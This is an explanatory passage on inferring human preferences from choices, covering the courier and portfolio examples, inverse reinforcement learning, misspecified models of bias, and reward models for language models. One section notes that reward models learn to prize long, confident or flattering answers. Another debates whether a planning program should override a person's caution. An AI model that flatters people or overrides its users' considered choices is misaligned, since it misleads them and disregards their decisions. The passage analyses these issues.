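An investment portfolio poses the courier's problem in another form. Someone who holds few shares may be risk averse, or may find shares costly to trade. Suppose an investor divides money between cash, which earns nothing, and a fund with expected return μ and variance 0.04. The investor has risk aversion θ and counts the fund as costing c per unit held. The best share of money to put in the fund is

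(μ − c) / (0.04 × θ)

If the expected return μ is 5%, an investor with θ = 10 and no cost holds 12.5% in the fund, and so does one with θ = 5 and a cost of 2.5%. If μ rises to 10%, the first investor holds 25% and the second 37.5%. The change in expected return therefore lets us tell risk aversion from cost, just as the change in timetable did for the courier.

Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, use such changes to estimate risk aversion, sensitivity to transaction costs and a penalty on carbon-intensive assets. They look for the preferences whose optimal portfolios are closest to the observed ones. Their identification theorem covers risk aversion and costs. It requires that the scale of the preferences is fixed and that market changes lead the investor to hold different sets of assets at different times.

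The method was tested on simulated investors who made 100 decisions about ten assets, and the test was repeated 100 times. A later test added shocks to volatility or transaction costs. The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

| Preference | True values | Average error | Coverage, first test | Coverage, with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 1 to 10 | +4.33 | 0% | 31.5–39.1% |
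| Transaction costs | 0 to 0.5 | −0.26 | 100% | 32.2–35.0% |
| Carbon penalty | 0 to 2 | −0.18 | 0% | 70.5–73.4% |

These results are poor, especially since the simulated investors optimised exactly the objective the method assumes. The estimates of risk aversion were far too high on average. Cha and colleagues call transaction costs highly identifiable, but the average error in their cost estimates is more than half the largest cost they tested. They also describe coverage as close to 95% in most settings, which their tables contradict.

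Part of the difficulty is that portfolios respond less to risk aversion as it rises. In the two-asset example with no cost, going from θ = 5 to θ = 10 moves only 12.5% of the investor's money, so a small discrepancy in the portfolio implies a large change in the inferred θ. Cha and colleagues also include an example with real fund prices, but they set risk aversion at 3 and don't infer anything about real investors.

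Other researchers ask investors for information other than choices. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) describes an automated adviser whose client scores a proposed investment and indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. If the client has CARA utility and scores without error, one answer determines κ. If the errors average out to zero, the adviser can average the values of κ implied by successive scores, and the recommended investment approaches the right one at a rate of 1/√N over N scores. A client who consistently scores too cautiously would still mislead the adviser, however many scores they gave. In *Preference-fitting Framework*, Dai, Liang and Liu (2026) construct a whole utility curve from targets the investor states instead of from choices. One such target is a 90% chance of ending up with more than a certain sum. This method works only if investors can state targets that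 reflect what they want.

### A theorem about goals and errors

All these methods assume something about how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and carelessness.

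1. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy π in every situation, so further observation can't add anything.
2. The only test that behaviour provides is whether a planner and a reward function together produce the policy, that is, whether p(R) = π.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner passes this test. One that ignores the reward function and always returns π will do.
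4. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The result is worse than the reward ambiguity for risk-neutral agents. Observing more environments can reduce that ambiguity but doesn't help here, because π already covers every environment. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

For a courier who always takes the 40-minute route, three of the possible splits are very simple.

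| Split | Planner | Reward for the first route | Reward for the second | Route that serves the courier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | First |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Second |
| Indifferent | Takes the first route whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

The solution at the start of this section also has an anti-rational counterpart. A courier who enjoys travel time and cobbles, but has a β of −0.5 and so tends to choose the option they like less, would produce the same three frequencies. Choice frequencies can't distinguish the two couriers, so we ruled out the second by assuming that β is positive.

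### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists usually avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the true split has no advantage by this measure.

For any split that fits the behaviour, including the one with the shortest program, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy π. Adding a few lines to that shortest program turns π into any of the three splits in the table. For the fully rational split, for example, these lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The programs for all three splits are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward function gives a split whose program is about as long as the true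 split's, but in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, they also need the true split to be clearly longer than the shortest one. They conjecture that it is and support this with qualitative arguments. A realistic account of human planning would have to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and centuries of work haven't produced a simple theory of it.

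The conjecture matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the true split were the shortest and its rivals were only 20 bits longer, it would be about a million times as probable as each rival. A gap of 20 bits could still count as "slightly longer", and the lengths also depend on the programming language. The argument therefore casts doubt on whether simplicity is enough but doesn't prove that it isn't.

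Some people have proposed other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three splits in the table. But an analyst could still divide the complexity between them in almost any proportion by treating the courier as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in others.

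A more general objection is that the argument would also undermine physics, where different theories can fit the same observations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the same authors, responds that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which we use. With preferences it does matter, because the fully rational and anti-rational splits predict the same behaviour, but a dispatcher who wanted to help would send the courier down a different route under each.

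### Assumptions and evidence that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set of them that would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

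Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two such sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since the anti-rational planner is equally consistent. The first set therefore also includes the assumption that the person is close to optimal. In the second, the added assumption is that the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A dispatcher could meet this condition by paying the courier a large bonus for speed on a few trips. The dispatcher could then learn how the courier plans on those trips and assume the courier plans the same way on others.

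Shah and colleagues used simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards and hazards. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the odds of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit, even when some of the rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better overall. Better networks than those of 2019 could change that result, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

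Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

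This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" may represent something else, and a human brain has no labels. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is another action. An observer who takes it as evidence must assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

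## Learning human preferences when the model of error is wrong

Most programs that learn preferences from behaviour separate goals from errors by assuming softmax choice, which allows for random mistakes. With a positive β, a person takes the better of two options more than half the time, so under this model, whatever someone does on most days must be what they prefer. But false beliefs and temptations push a person towards the same inferior option again and again, and a softmax model treats each repetition as more evidence that the person likes it.

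Suppose the courier puts the chance of a delay on the second route at 0.3, when it is 0.2. The courier then expects that route to average 42 minutes, and with β = 0.5 takes the 40-minute route on 73% of days. A dispatcher who assumes that the courier knows the true odds solves 0.5 × (38 + c − 40) = 1 and infers a hidden cost of 4 minutes. A longer record would only make the dispatcher more confident in this estimate. The city could then pave the cobbles to remove the inferred cost and see no change in the courier's behaviour.

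### Donuts on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies people whose plans change as a reward gets closer. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 per day, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

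In the main example, someone is looking for lunch, and the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. The donut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is two steps further on. Each place gives some satisfaction on arrival and some satisfaction or regret one step later. The values below, with k = 1, produce the conflict.

| Place | On arrival | One step later | Total | Discounted value at the start | Discounted value outside the donut shop |
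|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop | 10 | −4 | 6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Vegetarian café | 4 | 12 | 16 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

A person who doesn't foresee the change of mind sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts, while someone who foresees it takes a longer route. If that route takes seven steps instead of five, the café is still worth 1.8 at the start, slightly more than the donuts.

Suppose an observer sees a person eat lunch three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a café reached by the long way round. A softmax model of the choice between the two places estimates that donuts are worth (log 2)/β more to the person, although in this example the café is worth 10 more in total. Evans and colleagues built a model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and from three such lunches it gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred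 a preference for donuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café. The 95% interval is 7 points either way, which includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the person go to the café twice. They rated temptation as the best explanation for a later stop for donuts, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for taking the long way round. Without those earlier visits, people more often suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief. For example, the person taking the long way may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The café would then be a second choice, and a model that assumes full knowledge would get the preference wrong in a different way.

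The diners were fictional, so there was no true preference to check against. But the example shows why predicting behaviour accurately is not enough to identify preferences. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict each time that person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Which mistakes in the model are harmless

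In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading, assuming the analyst has unlimited data from one environment. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank every policy in the same order.

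| Model the analyst assumes | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | Only if the model is exactly true | Not guaranteed even then |
| Softmax over ordinary Q values | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If nothing except β is wrong |
| Softmax over soft Q values | No simple condition known | If nothing except the weight on entropy is wrong |

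Some errors meet the condition in the second row. If a courier slips at a fixed rate of 27% whatever the stakes, softmax describes the slips badly but still identifies the best route. The misinformed courier and the donut eater fail the condition, because the option they choose most often is not the best one for them.

In this table, a wrong β changes only the scale of the rewards, but outside the environment where the analyst collected the data, it can also change which option looks better. The earlier courier takes the 40-minute route on 60 days in 100 when the cobbled route takes 38 minutes. The hidden cost of the cobbles is 2.8 minutes if β is 0.5 and 6.1 minutes if β is 0.1, and either value makes the 40-minute route better. If the city cuts the cobbled route to 36 minutes, the cobbled route is better if β is 0.5, but the 40-minute route is still better if β is 0.1.

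If the assumed discount factor γ or transition probabilities are wrong, none of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the error can be, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The worst-case error is at least 0.5, however small the mistake in γ.

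The courier with the bicycle shows how this can happen. With γ = 0.5 and a cost of 1 each for a worn bicycle and a service, the log odds of having a service are 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. An analyst who wrongly assumes that γ is 0.51, but knows the cost of a worn bicycle, infers that a service costs 1.01, which is close enough. An analyst who allows any costs could instead conclude that a worn bicycle is *better* than a fresh one by 100 and that a service brings a benefit of 50.5. At γ = 0.51, this also gives log odds of 50.5 − 51 = −0.5. At the true γ, the same reward gives log odds of +0.5, so having a service is the better choice under this reward but the worse choice under the true one.

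The two huge numbers nearly cancel, so a tiny error in γ is enough to change which is larger. An analyst can avoid this problem by ruling out such rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind but warn that the allowed rewards must still include the true one.

Another of their theorems shows that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including softmax, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an error of almost 1 in the inferred reward. Near-indifference is enough to prove it. A courier with β = 0.5 takes the first route on 50.1% of days if it is better by 0.01 minutes, and on 49.9% if it is worse by 0.01 minutes. Confusing the two cases reverses the ranking, which counts as the largest possible error, but the courier loses at most 0.01 minutes a day in that environment. The theorem is therefore less worrying for someone choosing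 today's route than for someone who needs the reward itself.

The analyst can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. For example, if the analyst doesn't know that a tunnel bans bicycles, a bicycle courier who never uses it will seem to dislike tunnels.

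### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they begin with a negative theorem. Given any set of recorded actions from a continuous range, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the recorded actions, which is unlike how human biases work.

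They then assume that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the unknown reward parameters. Roughly, if a higher value for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, an even higher value can't make vanilla more likely again. Under this assumption

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/s) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

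where s measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. The divergence is the average log-likelihood the analyst loses per choice by using the wrong model. Halving it halves the largest possible error, so work on better models of people pays off.

The assumption fails for softmax noise on CRRA utilities. As ω rises, the chance of taking the $60 gamble falls and then climbs again, which no concave function can do. So the guarantee does not cover the usual way of estimating risk aversion from noisy choices.

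The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in γ. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, their formula gives a bound of 40. A divergence of 40 would mean the model typically gave the person's choices a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provide, and that the distance between two rewards' parameters can be small even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Both objections are fair. In the bicycle example, a small error in γ did little harm with one unknown cost but could reverse the answer with two, which suggests how the two sets of results can both hold.

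Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program inferred the pad's position from their play. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to copy the ten players, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily, with no sudden failures.

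This test is useful because the experimenters knew the right answer, which is rare with human data. It was also easy, because only one number was unknown and the improved models were mixtures containing more and more of the policy they had to explain. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it brings the model closer to the true policy.

### Biases that give preferences away

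A bias can even help the analyst infer a person's preferences, if the analyst knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. Some overestimated their control over chance, some were too optimistic, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The analyst knew the bias and its strength, and had to work out which of 64 reward functions each simulated person had.

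With 30 recorded steps, every bias except one modelled on prospect theory had some strength at which the analyst learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one, and optimism helped most. Chan and colleagues explain the effect with an example of two drivers. A far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether they like high or low speeds, because one plan suits both tastes. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the behaviour reveals the taste. Softmax errors can help in a similar way.

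The benefit disappears if the analyst has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the results could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. A model with the right type of bias and roughly the right strength still did better than the noisy model. These were all simulations, partly because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up their true reward.

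Uncertainty about the world can also make preferences easier to infer, as *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows for decisions between two options. If a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, then treating and not treating have equal expected harm at that threshold, so the doctor must think a missed case is four times as bad as needless treatment. An observer needs borderline patients to locate the threshold, and would learn almost nothing about that ratio if every patient were obviously ill or obviously well. The paper proves that sufficiently uncertain decisions can identify the person's exact trade-off even if the person does not decide optimally.

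### Guessing β too low or too high

Many programs still need someone to supply β. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that number is wrong. They simulated experts at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and ran their Bayesian method on each expert four times, once with each value of β. They repeated this for 30 random seeds, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared how much probability the expert and the learner gave to the truly optimal action.

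Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate worked best. Using the right value mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew.

Guessing too high a value of β is dangerous when data are scarce, as the courier example shows. Suppose the hidden cost of the cobbles is either 0 or 5 minutes and the dispatcher sees one trip by the 40-minute route. At β = 0.5, that trip favours 5 minutes over 0 by odds of 3 to 1. At β = 2, the odds are 55 to 1. If the true value of β is 0.5, a dispatcher who assumes 2 will treat an ordinary slip as near-proof that the hidden cost is 5 minutes. A dispatcher who assumes 0.1 will only learn slowly.

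Bajgar and colleagues did not measure errors in the reward itself, so their finding is about choosing good actions in small grid worlds. It would be a poor guide to estimating the size of a cost, because too low a β can make a cost look much larger than it is, as with the cobbles, and more data would not correct the error.

### Carelessness about some things and not others

A person may also be more careful about some things than others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let the cup pass at varying distances from a laptop. These demonstrations don't show whether the laptop doesn't matter to the teacher or whether the teacher was too busy to show that it does.

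Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient. The probability of a movement is then proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + …)

where fᵢ is the total of a feature along the movement and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. Demonstrations reveal only the products βᵢθᵢ, so a product near zero could mean indifference or inattention. This is the old ambiguity between β and the size of the costs, repeated for every feature.

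To resolve it, their robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, names the most suspicious ones, and asks the person to demonstrate again while attending to those. In the final fit, each set of demonstrations gets a high β for the features the person was presumably watching and a low β for the rest. Merker and colleagues tune these two values on simulated feedback rather than estimating them for each person.

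In simulations with one neglected feature, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. The simulated teachers ignored the neglected feature completely, which probably made it easier to spot.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before some demonstrations the robot named the feature it was unsure about, before others it showed them its current plan, and before the rest it gave no guidance. New demonstrations raised the score of the learned behaviour by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and lowered it by 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after showing the plan. (The score is a fraction of the range between the worst and best available movements, so all three changes are small.)

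However, only the first group's data had received the special weights. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weights to all three groups, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weights, the first group's demonstrations also lowered the score, by 0.017. The advantage seems to come more from knowing what people were attending to than from better demonstrations. The researchers also told participants that all four goals mattered and always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the method can recognise real indifference.

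This aim is more modest than that of Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn a person's whole way of planning. A robot that asks about one feature at a time needs to learn much less, but it still has to assume that people attend to what it asks about.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often learn preferences from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r. The usual rule takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

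P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is softmax choice between two options with β fixed at 1, so the noise in people's judgements sets the scale of the scores.

That scale becomes a problem when noise varies between topics. Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two recipes 73% of the time, which makes the difference in score about 1. Now suppose two legal answers differ just as much in quality, but half of the raters don't understand the question and choose at random. The better answer wins only 61.5% of the time, and the difference in score drops to 0.47. A program trained on these scores will weight quality in recipes more than twice as heavily as quality in legal advice.

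Systematic errors are harder to deal with. If raters tend to favour long, confident or flattering answers, the reward model scores those qualities as valuable, and more comparisons by the same raters reinforce this. Disagreement is also a problem. If 60% of people firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other, the fitted scores are the same as if everyone were nearly indifferent, which is McFadden's point about a population of couriers.

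Choice noise can also affect how much risk the program takes. Suppose raters prefer an adequate answer to a wrong one in 95% of comparisons, and an excellent answer to an adequate one in 60%. The differences in score are 2.94 and 0.41. A program that maximises its average score will choose a certain adequate answer over an 80% chance of an excellent one and a 20% chance of a wrong one, because 0.8 × 0.41 is less than 0.2 × 2.94. Now suppose the mistake in the wrong answer is subtle, so raters prefer the adequate answer only 60% of the time. The difference between those two scores shrinks to 0.41 and the program chooses the gamble, although the mistake may do just as much harm. The program's choice therefore depends on how easily raters notice a mistake, which may not match how much they would mind the consequences.

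### Whether to adopt a person's caution

Suppose a dispatcher knows that the courier takes the 40-minute route out of caution. Should a program that plans the courier's trips be equally cautious?

If the courier's caution comes from a false belief about delays, few people would want the program to copy it. The program can use the true odds of a delay and keep the courier's attitude to risk. The dispute is about caution that remains when the courier knows the odds.

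One view is that risk aversion is a preference like any other. Expected utility theory allows any shape of utility curve, so a courier who takes a route that is two minutes slower on average to avoid the risk of a 70-minute trip breaks none of its rules. It is the courier who has to apologise to the customer for a late delivery. An outsider who calls the caution a mistake may have missed something, such as a hidden cost, and the methods for telling mistakes from hidden costs are not reliable enough to justify overruling many people.

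Those who would correct the caution can point to its effect over a year. Over 250 trips, the second route saves 500 minutes on average and has only about a 3% chance of being slower overall. A CARA courier with κ = 0.02 who judged the year's total would still refuse it, because certainty equivalents add across independent trips, giving 250 × 41 minutes for the second route against 250 × 40 for the first. Probably few couriers would stand by that choice after seeing the annual figures. Rabin makes the same point more generally in his argument about small and large gambles.

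The courier's caution makes sense if each late delivery loses a customer, but not if the courier only wants to get home earlier on average. In the first case the harm comes trip by trip, so the annual total is the wrong measure. Behaviour on single trips can't show which case is true, but the courier may be able to say.

An obvious compromise is to show the courier the true odds and the yearly figures, then respect the choice they make. But that choice may depend on which figures they see first. Similarly, the donut eater prefers the café at the start of the walk but the donuts at the door of the shop. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted total as the true preference. This is a reasonable choice, but they made it when they built the model and could not have inferred it from any record of lunches.

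A program may have to act before anyone has resolved this. Let q be the probability that the courier really has κ = 0.02 rather than a mistaken belief about the odds. Sending the courier down the second route is as bad as adding 1 minute to each trip in the first case and saves 2 minutes in the second, so it helps on average if q is below 2/3. This calculation gives no weight to the courier's own choice. Someone who thinks overruling people is itself a harm would demand much stronger evidence of a mistake. The case for deferring is weaker when other people bear the risk, as when a driver follows too closely.

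In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton question whether AI systems should be aligned to preferences at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that rational people need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Under such a standard, an AI financial adviser might have to explain the odds, ask how large a loss the client could bear, and refuse some gambles even if the client's past choices suggest that the client likes them.

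This leaves less to infer, but a good adviser still has to find out how much risk a particular client wants, and the people negotiating the standard have preferences of their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incommensurable, so that neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either. This affects estimation more directly, because someone choosing between such options might split their choices evenly, and an analyst would read this as indifference. The analyst could test for indifference by improving one option slightly. If the courier is indifferent and β is 0.5, making one route a minute faster should raise its share from 50% to 62%. If the share hardly moves, fitting a softmax model will give a low β, which the analyst would read as carelessness, though the person may have no settled way of trading one thing against the other.
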